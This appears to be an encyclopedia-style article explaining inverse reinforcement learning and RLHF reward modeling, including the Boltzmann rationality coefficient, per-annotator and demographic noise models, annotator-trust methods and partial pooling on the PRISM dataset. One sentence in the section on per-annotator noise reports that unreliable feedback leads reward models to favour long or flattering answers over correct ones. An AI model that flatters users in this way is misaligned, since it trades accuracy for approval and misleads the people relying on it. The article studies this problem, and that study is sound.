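# Population-specific bias models in inverse reinforcement learning and reward modeling

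## How machines infer values from choices, and what a bias model is

Inverse reinforcement learning and reward modeling are methods of inferring people's values from their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, such as the routes drivers take. Reward modeling, as chatbot developers use it, starts from people's comparisons of two answers. Both need a bias model, which is a set of assumptions about how people's choices depart from their values. These assumptions are usually the same for everyone. A population-specific bias model lets them differ between people or groups, so that one person's choices may be treated as a closer guide to their values than another's, or corrected in a different direction.

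### Rewards from behaviour

Both methods grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that represents how much somebody values an outcome. Sometimes this number is easy to write down. In chess, for example, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0 (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). It is harder to write down for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give these examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and warn that a rough hand-written reward often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what people wanted.

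Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) to infer the reward function (the rule that assigns a reward to each situation and action) from observed, optimal behaviour. Researchers using this approach record the situations a person faced and the actions the person took. They propose a reward function, compute how somebody with those rewards would act, and adjust the rewards until the computed behaviour matches the record as closely as possible. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

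The result depends heavily on the step in which the researchers compute how somebody with those rewards would act. This step requires a planner, the possibly flawed procedure by which a person turns what they value into choices. Ng and Russell assumed a perfect planner. Under that assumption, a driver who misses an exit must have wanted to miss it, so the fitted rewards will make the detour look attractive. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recount how quickly the field abandoned this assumption. Several groups, with different motives, arrived at the same replacement, a planner that is exponentially more likely to choose better actions but never certain to choose them.

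### The formula

For a choice between two options, A and B, the replacement looks like this:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

The left side is the probability that the person picks A. On the right, r(A) and r(B) are the rewards the person attaches to the two options. The logistic function σ, defined as σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. The remaining symbol, β, is the rationality coefficient, a number for how closely choices follow reward. Researchers call this the Boltzmann model, or, when the choice is between two things and β is left out, the Bradley-Terry model. (Other papers use the letter β for other quantities, such as an economist's discount factor.)

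Suppose A is worth 1 unit more to a person than B. At β = 0, they choose at random, so they pick A 50% of the time. They pick A 55% of the time at β = 0.2, 73% at β = 1, and 95% at β = 3, and the probability approaches 100% as β grows. A negative β describes someone who usually chooses the option they value less. At β = −1, they pick A only 27% of the time.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification for the Boltzmann formula. If an observer knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, many patterns of choice fit that description. The Boltzmann pattern has the greatest entropy of these, which means that it is as spread out as the known facts allow and adds no further assumption about the person. A wider margin gives a lower β.

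*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to derive the same formula. The person adds a random disturbance to the value of each option and chooses the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly that formula.

Economists, who have long used the same mathematics, mostly attribute that disturbance to things the chooser can see and the observer cannot, rather than to error. As Rawat and Rust explain, they assume that the chooser takes these things into account and chooses optimally. A driver's odd detour may be a mistake, or it may be a stop at a school gate that is missing from the data. The probabilities are the same under both interpretations.

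### Rewards from comparisons

People cannot demonstrate a task they cannot perform. Few can do a backflip, but nearly anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which clip was better. A neural network, the reward model, assigned a reward to each clip. The formula turned the two rewards into a predicted probability, and training adjusted the network until its predictions fitted the contractors' answers. The researchers liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A second network learned to collect the predicted reward, and it learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

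OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, and the engineers broke each ranking into pairs, so nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. They then trained a network to give each answer a single score, so that the preferred answer in each pair tended to score higher. Finally, they trained the language model to write answers that scored well.

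This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now one stage of a longer process. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last revised in September 2026, places it beside training on example answers and training on problems whose solutions a program can check. Developers also use language models as judges in place of human annotators. Lambert reports that the many proposed changes to the Bradley-Terry recipe have not produced a new best practice. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statisticians' survey whose main title is also *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this method still relies on the Bradley-Terry link between reward gaps and choice probabilities.

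### Noise and systematic bias

A commuter who buys the same coffee every morning sometimes taps the wrong size on the screen. Some days the cup is too large and some days too small. This is noise, a random departure from what the person prefers, with no fixed direction. The same commuter sets an alarm for six in order to go running, chooses another half hour in bed each time it rings, and regrets it by breakfast. That departure goes the same way every time, towards the present, and so it is a systematic bias. (At least, it is if the commuter really does value the run more than the sleep. The snooze button alone does not settle that.)

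More data can compensate for random noise in people's choices, but not for a systematic bias. At any β above zero, a person picks the better of two options more than half the time, so enough repeated choices will show which option is better. But if a bias leads people to pick the worse option 70% of the time, a million choices will only confirm that rate, and anyone who fits the formula with a positive β will assign the worse option the higher reward.

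Psychologists have documented many such quirks. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, cite the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, and most judge her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be correct, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Doctors can anchor on a first diagnosis of asthma and discount later signs of heart failure. Kaufmann and colleagues describe evidence that annotators of chatbot answers favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are harder to check.

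Research is mixed on whether β can stand in for biases like these. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do even when the reward is known, researchers who use it to infer rewards from behaviour will not find the correct one. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with known systematic biases and found that a fitted β still recovered rewards better than a default of 1. Both can be true, because a lower β makes the system rely less on a biased person's choices, which limits the damage but does not correct the bias.

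### One β for everyone

In practice, few developers fit β. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier researchers had mostly left it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or had fixed it by rule of thumb. Four years later, Horter and colleagues still described using a fixed constant for all annotators as typical. Christiano and colleagues separately accounted for carelessness by assuming that every rater had the same 10% chance of answering at random, however obvious the comparison was.

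Setting β to 1 is nearly harmless when modeling a single person. The coefficient and the reward gap enter the formula only as a product, so a gap of 3 at β = 1 gives the same 95% probability as a gap of 1 at β = 3. Unless something else fixes the scale of the rewards, setting β to 1 only chooses their unit of measurement. But when two people share one reward function, setting β to 1 for both also assumes that their choices are equally reliable.

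The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, even though they had detailed instructions and OpenAI had screened them partly, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, for agreement with its own researchers. The reward model could give each answer only one score, so it could not represent their disagreement.

For a rough estimate, suppose that every pair of answers had the same reward gap and that the contractors judged independently. Two of them would agree 72.6% of the time if each picked the better answer about 84% of the time. If all the contractors shared one reward, roughly one judgement in six was therefore a mistake. Some no doubt were, but others may have come from contractors who wanted something different from an answer, such as more caution or fewer words. A single shared reward cannot represent such differences.

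### Four models

There are several ways to loosen the convention. Ghosal and colleagues fit a different β for each type of feedback, because comparing two things may be easier than demonstrating one. Horter and colleagues vary β from one judgement to the next, lowering it where a language model detects a likely cognitive bias. A third option is to vary β between people. Since β and the reward can each be shared or vary between people, there are four possible models. In the table, a small i marks whatever is specific to person i.

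| Model | Chance that person i picks A over B | What a disagreement between two people means |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, shared bias | σ(β(r(A) − r(B))) | Somebody slipped, and it could equally have been either |
| Shared reward, separate biases | σ(βᵢ(r(A) − r(B))) | Somebody slipped, probably the one with the lower β |
| Separate rewards, shared bias | σ(β(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B))) | They may want different things |
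| Separate rewards, separate biases | σ(βᵢ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B))) | They may want different things, or one is less reliable |

The formulas represent only differences in noise. To model a person's systematic bias, researchers must also change the planner, for instance by adding a term for how much that person overweights the present.

InstructGPT's reward model belongs in the top row. Liu and colleagues list several studies that give each annotator a separate β, and several others that give each annotator or subgroup a separate reward. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) is an example of separate rewards with a shared bias. It is about how preferences differ from person to person, and its version of the Bradley-Terry formula has no β.

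Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, compare many pairs of answers, one blunt and one gentle. Ana picks the blunt answer 95% of the time and Ben 55%. If a researcher assumes a shared reward and separate biases, both annotators can value bluntness by the same margin of 1, with a β of 3 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. This would mean that Ben agrees with Ana but is not paying attention. If the researcher instead assumes separate rewards and a shared β of 1, Ana values bluntness by a margin of 2.9 and Ben by 0.2. In that case Ben is paying attention and has little preference between the answers. Both accounts fit the percentages equally well.

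Another person, Cleo, picks the blunt answer 27% of the time. If each person has a separate reward, her choices suggest that she likes gentle answers. If everyone must share Ana's reward, her β is −1, which means she tends to choose the answer she likes less.

These labels affect training. In a model with a shared reward, each comparison shifts the estimated reward gap in proportion to β(1 − P), where P is the probability the model currently gives to the choice the person made. While the estimated gap is zero, P is one half for everybody, so one comparison from Ana shifts the estimate fifteen times as much as one from Ben. A developer should want this if Ben is careless. But if he is merely indifferent to bluntness, the developer has given his opinion less weight because it differs from Ana's, and the finished chatbot will be blunter than he and people like him would choose.

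A developer can also make the opposite mistake by giving each person a separate reward function and assuming that everyone is equally reliable. The developer will then mistake the commuter's use of the snooze button for a considered preference for sleep, and the annotators' bias toward confident prose for a value to satisfy.

The choice among the four models determines whether a disagreement is recorded as a difference in values or as a mistake. When, if ever, an annotator or a group should get a separate noise level or systematic bias depends partly on what the system is for. Liu and colleagues argue that the central difficulty is deciding whether to estimate an average over everybody, a subgroup's values or one person's own. The answer also depends on evidence, since choice data can determine more of some models than of others.

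## One reward, a separate noise level for each annotator

Annotators differ in ways unrelated to their values. Some read both answers to the end, while others skim. A nurse will catch a wrong dose that a careful layperson misses, and most people judge less well in the last hour of a shift than in the first. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, lists knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases among the reasons annotators make mistakes. It also identifies unreliable feedback as a cause of reward models favouring long or flattering answers over correct ones. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) adds that annotation platforms mix crowdworkers with specialists.

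The simplest way to represent such differences is the model with a shared reward and separate biases, σ(βᵢ(r(A) − r(B))).

### What a separate β changes

Suppose accuracy adds 3 units to an answer's reward and brevity adds half a unit, and Ana (β = 3) and Ben (β = 0.2) agree on both values. Ana compares only answers that differ in length, and picks the shorter one 82% of the time. Ben compares only answers that differ in accuracy, and picks the accurate one 65% of the time. A developer who sets β to 1 for both will infer that brevity is worth 1.5 and accuracy 0.6. The resulting chatbot will give up accuracy for brevity, even though both annotators value accuracy more.

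If Ana and Ben each judge half of every kind of pair, the learned reward correctly ranks accuracy above brevity, but accuracy appears to be worth about twice as much when it is really worth six times as much. No single β shared by both annotators fixes this. Freedman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Shirali and colleagues that a single Boltzmann model cannot represent a mixture of Boltzmann choosers with different βs.

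To fit the model, the developer adjusts the rewards and the βs until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Each comparison moves the estimated reward gap, Δ = r(A) − r(B), in proportion to βᵢ(1 − P), which is why one from Ana counted as much as fifteen of Ben's. The statistical information each comparison provides about the gap is βᵢ²P(1 − P), so when the true gap is close to zero, a developer needs 225 of Ben's answers to learn as much as from one of Ana's.

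Fitting also adjusts each βᵢ. If annotator i picks A, the log-probability of that choice has a slope of Δ(1 − P) with respect to βᵢ, which is positive if the current reward model scores A higher than the other answer and negative if it scores A lower. The fitted βᵢ therefore measures how well the annotator agrees with a reward estimate that the other annotators helped to produce. It measures reliability only if that estimate is roughly right and all annotators share one reward.

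### From crowdsourcing to reward learning

The idea comes from crowdsourcing, where many strangers label the same items and whoever uses the labels has to decide whose to trust. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this history. GLAD (Jacob Whitehill and colleagues, 2009) gave each worker an expertise score that was positive for reliable workers, zero for uninformative ones and negative for those who were systematically wrong. *Modeling Annotator Expertise* (2010) let a person's expertise vary from item to item, assuming that everyone knows a little about something.

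Crowd-BT, published by Xi Chen and colleagues in 2013, dealt with pairwise comparisons. Its formula has no β:

P(i picks A over B) = qᵢσ(Δ) + (1 − qᵢ)σ(−Δ)

Here qᵢ is the probability that the annotator reports the judgement the ordinary formula would produce, and otherwise they report the reverse. The 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed for every rater is the same formula with q fixed at 0.95. An annotator with a low but positive β makes most of their mistakes on close calls and almost none when one answer is far better, whereas an annotator with a low q also makes mistakes on obvious comparisons. So β is roughly a model of limited skill, and q of inattention.

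Crowd-BT ranked a fixed list of items, but a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, including new ones from the program trained on it. Several groups have modeled annotator reliability in this setting. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates the reliability of each trainer while a program learns from their advice. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) does something similar for people who demonstrate a task, and lets each person's skill vary across parts of the task. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) extended inverse reinforcement learning to account for differences between demonstrators, with one term for the variability of a demonstrator's actions and another for a bias in the reward they pursue.

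*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) uses crowdsourcing methods to estimate each user's accuracy from comparisons before training the reward model. It can also identify groups of annotators who hold a minority view. For language models, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) object in *REALM* to the usual majority vote or average because it discards who gave each label. They instead learn an expertise value for each annotator during fine-tuning.

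### Measuring β

If the rewards are already known, a researcher doesn't have to judge annotators by how much they agree with one another. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in 2022 by asking people to act as though they had a particular reward function and fitting β to their behavior. They fitted β for types of feedback, but the same procedure would work for individual annotators.

In their simulations, a person navigated a small grid in which the colour of each square determined its reward. The researchers fitted β on four known reward functions, with five queries for each, and then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more queries. They scored the result by regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred values instead of the true ones. When the simulated person followed the Boltzmann formula, the fitted β did about as well as the true β, and far better than the default of 1 when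 choices were very noisy.

Fitting β helped with only some systematic biases. It reduced regret for people who neglected the future and for people who attended only to the most intense moments of an experience, but not for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes or of bad ones. Even where fitting β helped, a model with the exact bias built in often did much better.

In the user study that followed, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the controls for the demonstrations slippery. Fitting β improved what they could learn from the demonstrations, but it made little difference to the comparisons because the participants answered those almost perfectly. The study therefore gives only weak support for fitting β to the data that chatbot developers collect, which consist mostly of comparisons,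 although comparing two long answers is much harder than comparing two paths on a grid.

The most useful finding is that assuming too high a β does much more harm than assuming one that is too low. Suppose somebody slips and picks the option that is worth one unit less to them. Under their true reward, this choice has a probability of 27% if β is 1, about 5% if β is 3, and less than 1 in 20,000 if β is 10. Bayes' rule multiplies the researcher's belief in each candidate reward by that candidate's probability of producing the choice, so a researcher who assumes a β of 10 will nearly rule out the true reward after a single slip. A researcher who assumes too low a β becomes confident more slowly, but if the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting candidates whatever β the researcher assumed. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

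The advice is harder to follow with several annotators, because being cautious about one means trusting another more. If a developer assumes a low reliability only for Ben, the reward estimate will depend more heavily on Ana.

Calibration is also harder for some tasks than others, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher can ask a participant to pretend that red squares are worth more than blue ones, but it is much harder to get someone to judge medical advice or jokes by assigned values.

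Other researchers have tried to estimate β and the reward together. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulic proposed this for robots in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020). A robot could then offer a novice more help or learn from them more cautiously. *Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper by Taku Yamagata and colleagues, estimates several trainers' rationality from their pairwise choices, assuming they share the same utilities.

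Freedman and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, people's β values can be compared using a single question that everyone answers many times. The formula gives βᵢΔ = ln(P/(1 − P)) for each person, and if they all share one reward, the gap Δ is the same for all of them. Ana's 95% gives 2.9 and Ben's 55% gives 0.2, so her β is about fifteen times his, whatever the size of the gap.

Pavel Czempin and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks in *Improving reward learning by estimating annotator expertise* (2025). As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, the method learns the reward and the annotators' expertise together from a fixed set of preferences. An annotator's expertise can depend on the situation, so β may be high for one kind of question and low for another, but in their main setting it cannot be negative. Czempin and colleagues choose among versions of the trained model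 by testing each on a trusted subset of the data. Somebody must therefore still decide whose answers to trust, as Ghosal and colleagues did by fixing the rewards in advance.

### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who knows that annotators differ can also decide who should answer each question. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) cites an example of specialisation from OpenAI, where researchers trained some annotators to judge summaries of Reddit posts and others to judge summaries of CNN articles. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four annotators, each with a high β for one region of a task and a low β elsewhere. They used PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for learning from comparisons, to train programs to balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged figure walk.

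When a randomly chosen annotator answered each question, the average final scores were 396 on the pole-balancing task and 259 on the walker task. When the annotator with the highest β for that question answered, the averages rose to 756 and 890. These averages cover only five runs, and the pole-balancing scores varied widely. The researchers supplied the βs themselves and left the problem of estimating them from people's answers to others.

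However, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less rational annotator is sometimes more informative than a more reliable one, because the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of a reward gap. For example, Ana picks the better answer practically every time at a gap of 3, as she would at a gap of 4. Ben picks it 65% of the time at a gap of 3 and 69% at a gap of 4. By the information formula above, one answer from Ben at a gap of 3 is worth about eight of Ana's.

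Barnett and colleagues tested the idea with 21 simulated annotators, whose βs ranged from 0 to 4, and pairs of restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Before each of 100 questions, their program calculated whose answer would most improve its estimate of the reward. It learned the reward more accurately than programs that asked the most rational annotator, a random one, or one with a β of 1 each time. It first asked annotators with high βs, whose answers showed which features were good, and later asked those with lower βs, whose answers showed how good the features were.

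This works only if the developer knows β. Ben's error rate of 35% implies a gap of 3 if his β is 0.2, but 1.5 if it is 0.4. Restaurants are also an awkward example for a model with a shared reward. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may disagree about them because their tastes differ, and leave that case to future work.

Freedman and colleagues added costs for asking, so a program must decide when to ask as well as whom. In one simulation, the program recommended conferences to a doctoral student and could consult three professors, whose judgement ranged from random to nearly perfect. Over 20 such problems, a version that chose which professor to ask learned the value of each type of paper much more accurately than one that could choose only when to ask.

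In another simulation, the "teachers" were tests for COVID-19 in a vaccine trial. A symptom survey cost an estimated $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a laboratory PCR test $62. The method identified the best vaccine while running few tests. A program that never tested anybody earned slightly more reward during the trial but did not identify the best vaccine.

The shared-reward model fits the vaccine trial far better than it fits the restaurant example. A patient either has COVID-19 or does not, and the three tests detect it with different accuracy. If two tests disagree, at least one is wrong, whereas two diners may disagree about a restaurant and both be right.

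### Trust, ignore or invert

Hosseini and colleagues let the coefficient go below zero. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning), learns one reward for everybody and a signed trust value for each annotator, which takes the place of βᵢ in the formula. An annotator's choices count in favour of what they picked if the value is positive, hardly count if it is near zero, and count in favour of the option they rejected if it is negative.

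Inversion makes sense when somebody has, for instance, misread the instructions and marked the worse clip every time. A developer who deletes those answers loses good data, because an annotator who is reliably wrong (β = −1) gives exactly as much information about the size of a reward gap as one who is reliably right (β = 1).

During training, an annotator's trust value rises if they agree with the current reward estimate and falls below zero if they consistently oppose it. If they answer at random, the average update is zero when their trust value is zero and otherwise moves it back towards zero. But positive trust indicates a reliable annotator only if the reward estimate has the correct sign. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the data fit the intended reward and its opposite equally well.

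Hosseini and colleagues rely on the majority to determine which annotators to treat as reliable. Every annotator starts with the same positive trust, and the reward model starts by giving everything a reward of zero. The first adjustment therefore counts everybody equally and moves the reward towards whatever the majority prefers. Annotators who agree with the majority then gain trust, which increases their influence on the reward. The method finds the intended reward if the reliable annotators are in the majority. If they are outnumbered, it learns the opposite reward and gives them negative trust.

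The researchers checked this on artificial data with a known reward. Reliable annotators had a β of 1, random ones a β of 0 and reversed ones a β of −1. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward pointed the right way, both for the zero start and for a start from large random rewards.

| Four simulated annotators | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
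| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When most annotators are reliable, the random start does worse because it begins with an arbitrary reward and first gives more weight to whichever annotators happen to agree with that reward.

The experiment covered all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, reversed and random annotators in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and did little better than chance when the two were tied. Reliable annotators therefore don't have to be a majority of the whole group, because random annotators favor neither direction. Many random annotators can still blur the result when the numbers of reliable and reversed annotators are nearly equal.

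The results were also sensible in milder cases. An annotator with a β of −0.25 received a less negative trust value than one with a β of −1. An annotator who reversed only some of their answers received a value near zero or slightly above it, so their answers had less influence but were not inverted.

The researchers then trained programs on four simulated control tasks. The first three tasks used three reliable annotators and one who gave reversed or random answers, and no two annotators judged the same pair. The baselines were PEBBLE, which weights all annotators equally, and RIME and MCP, which guard against individual bad comparisons without tracking who made them.

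With a reversed annotator, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time at a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, compared with 100% for a program trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In a door-opening task, TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the next best method scored 570. Its lead shrank when a random annotator replaced the reversed one, because every method could then learn something. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not designed for reversed annotators, so the wide margins come from a comparison that favours their method.

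The fourth task, walking, used five annotators and varying amounts of data. With two reliable and three random annotators, 500 comparisons produced a score of 263. Replacing one random annotator with a reversed one raised the score to 533. This advantage appeared in three of the four matched pairs of crowds and had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

A variant using the error model from crowdsourcing, with a q for each annotator instead of a signed β, learned more slowly, levelled off at about 850 compared with 950 for the full method, and dropped to about 700 near the end. Some of the full method's success comes from an additional weight that further reduces the influence of annotators with low trust. Without that weight, the full method's score stalled at around 550 because the random annotators still influenced the reward too much.

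These results show that a developer can identify a reversed annotator and use their answers without outside information, provided that there is one right answer and most of the people who are not guessing know it. Hosseini and colleagues simulated every annotator and gave each a single β for the whole task, which would not fit people whose reliability varies, such as those who get tired or specialize in one topic. They also designed the reversed annotators to be wrong. With real people, a negative trust value shows only that a person's choices tend to oppose those of the larger group. That person could have misread the instructions or could just as easily have different tastes. The case for inverting answers is therefore much stronger when a developer can check the result, such as whether a door is open, than when annotators judge which of two jokes is funnier.

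## Noise levels for demographic groups, and how different preferences get scored as low rationality

A developer needs many answers from an annotator to estimate that person's β, and most annotators give few. PRISM, a public dataset released by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues in 2024, contains ratings of chatbot responses by 1,500 people from 75 countries, along with details such as their age, religion and education. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) derived 42,306 pairwise comparisons from the first exchange of each conversation, or about 28 per person.

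Even a developer who knew every reward could not measure a person's β well from 28 comparisons. Suppose Dina's true β is 1.2 and every pair she judges has a reward gap Δ of 2. Each comparison then provides Δ²P(1 − P), or about 0.3, units of information about her β. The error variance of the estimate is one divided by the total information, or about 0.12, so the estimate will typically miss by about 0.35. It could easily be 0.85 or 1.55.

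A single annotator may provide too few comparisons to estimate β reliably, but a developer who estimates one β for everyone over 55, or for everyone in one country, can use hundreds or thousands. The group's β also provides a starting value for an annotator who has not judged anything yet.

### Partial pooling

A developer does not have to choose between Dina's own β and her group's. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

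pooled estimate = w × (own estimate) + (1 − w) × (group average), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true βs across the group's members, and s² is the error variance of one person's estimate. If members differ a lot, the group average is a poor guide to any of them, so Dina's own answers get more weight. If her estimate is very uncertain, her answers get less weight.

Suppose τ² is 0.04, so that members typically differ from the group average by about 0.2, and s² is 0.12. The weight is then 0.04/0.16, or 0.25. If the estimate of β from Dina's answers alone is 1.2 and her group's average is 0.8, the pooled estimate is 0.9. If she had judged nine times as many pairs, s² would fall to about 0.013, the weight would rise to 0.75, and the pooled estimate would be 1.1. If she had judged none, her estimate would be the group average, 0.8.

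A person with few labels therefore gets the group's score. On average this helps, because most people who look unusually careful or careless after 28 comparisons look that way partly by chance. But it underrates Dina, who is more careful than her group. If the group's average is too low, pooling also carries that error into every member's score, especially for those with the fewest labels.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used the same formula on PRISM for a milder purpose, to model differences in how raters use the scoring scale. PRISM participants scored each answer from 0 to 100. One person might give a decent answer 80 where another gives it 60, and some people use the whole range while others stay near the middle. Raj used a single reward model for everybody and fitted each rater a straight line whose offset and slope convert the model's reward into that person's scores. The method then pulls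 each line towards the average line for all raters, using the weight above.

Fitting a separate line for each person, with pooling, reduced the error in predicting that person's other ratings by 8.58% compared with one line for everybody. Without pooling, the reduction was 7.02%. The pooled lines began to help at about five ratings per person, while the unpooled lines needed twenty to match the single line. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, since adjusting only those reduced the error by 7.46%.

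An offset does not affect a comparison, because a generous rater adds the same amount to both answers. A positive slope does not change which answer scores higher either, so the model ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly both before and after the correction. PEBS changes the score it predicts a person will give an answer, but not the shared reward model, so nobody's opinion loses influence over that model.

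Two of Raj's findings bear on whether demographic groups are the right groups to pool towards. Raj tested six characteristics (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency) against the raters' slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and the offset survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. If groups explain so little, their members vary almost as much as the whole population, and Dina's age group is hardly a better guide to her than the overall average. P-GenRM, a rival method that learns a set of typical users from the ratings themselves, did better than PEBS in a strict test on whole unseen conversations, with reductions of 8.13% against 5.88%.

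The slopes in PEBS measure how strongly each person's scores follow the shared reward, which makes them its closest equivalent to β. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in what raters value, and little of it to noise in their ratings.

Even this mild form of pooling made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj warns that the method pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, and recommends a separate check on minority raters wherever unusual opinions matter.

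### β as a function of demographics

Liu, Lu and Sun go further and make β itself depend on who the annotator is. They keep a single reward for everybody and compute β from the annotator's profile, x:

P(A over B) = σ(β(x)(r(A) − r(B))), where β(x) = b(x) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is an entry in the profile, such as 1 for people in the United States and 0 for everyone else. Each γ is the amount that entry adds to β. The profile covers gender, age, education, employment, marital status, English fluency, religion, location, ethnicity, and familiarity with and use of language models. Fewer than 40 coefficients replace 1,500 separate βs. People with identical profiles get the same β, even if they answer differently.

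The remaining term, b(x), is a baseline that the researchers fix in advance. Without it, they could not estimate the model, because doubling every γ and halving every reward would leave every predicted choice the same. Fixing the baseline rules out this rescaling, provided that the other entries in the profile cannot add up to it. The baseline also settles the sign, and if it is positive, the researchers are assuming that people in the reference categories tend to choose the better answer.

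In the PRISM fit, the baseline is the first entry of the profile, which Liu, Lu and Sun do not name. If that entry is a constant 1, everyone starts from a β of 1 and the coefficients raise or lower it, which would fit the researchers' description of the coefficients as differences from a baseline group. If the entry marks membership of some category, the model gives that category an extra unit of β by assumption, more than three times the largest coefficient they report. The calculations below assume a constant 1.

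Finding the best rewards is a convex problem if the βs stay fixed, so a program can improve its answer step by step without getting stuck in a false optimum. Finding the βs is also convex if the rewards stay fixed, but finding both at once is not. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore use alternating gradient descent. In each round, their program adjusts the rewards slightly to make the recorded choices more probable, then holds the rewards fixed and does the same for the γs. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow, if the model is right and the program starts close enough to those values. In simulations where they knew the true values, their 95% confidence intervals contained those values about 95% of the time.

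For PRISM, they counted whichever answer a participant had scored higher as the preferred one. They computed rewards from 2,048 features that OPT-1.3B, a small language model trained mostly on English text, produces for each question and answer. These are some of the coefficients they report:

| Annotator's characteristic | Estimated change in β | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
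| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Located in the United States | +0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Male | +0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Religion "other" | −0.035 | −0.048 to −0.023 |
| Unsure whether they have used language models directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

Liu, Lu and Sun interpret these as differences in rationality, where a positive coefficient means that a group is more rational than the baseline group and a negative one means that it is less rational. They take the result for fluency as a sign that better English makes people's judgements more reliable. They describe annotators with a β of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial.

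The coefficients change how much each person's comparisons count. An American man aged 55 to 64 would have a β of about 1.49, while someone whose religion is "other" and who is otherwise in the reference categories would have a β of 0.97. When the model scores two answers equally, one comparison from the American would move its scores about one and a half times as far as one from the other person.

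Two technical problems cast doubt on the figures. The narrow confidence intervals assume that all 42,306 comparisons are independent, but these come from only 1,500 people, and several are often derived from one person's scores for a single set of answers. The researchers also assume that an annotator's profile is independent of the questions and answers, but PRISM participants wrote their own prompts. If Americans tend to ask about things that OPT-1.3B represents well, the shared reward will predict their choices better and their β will be higher, even if they are no more careful than anyone else.

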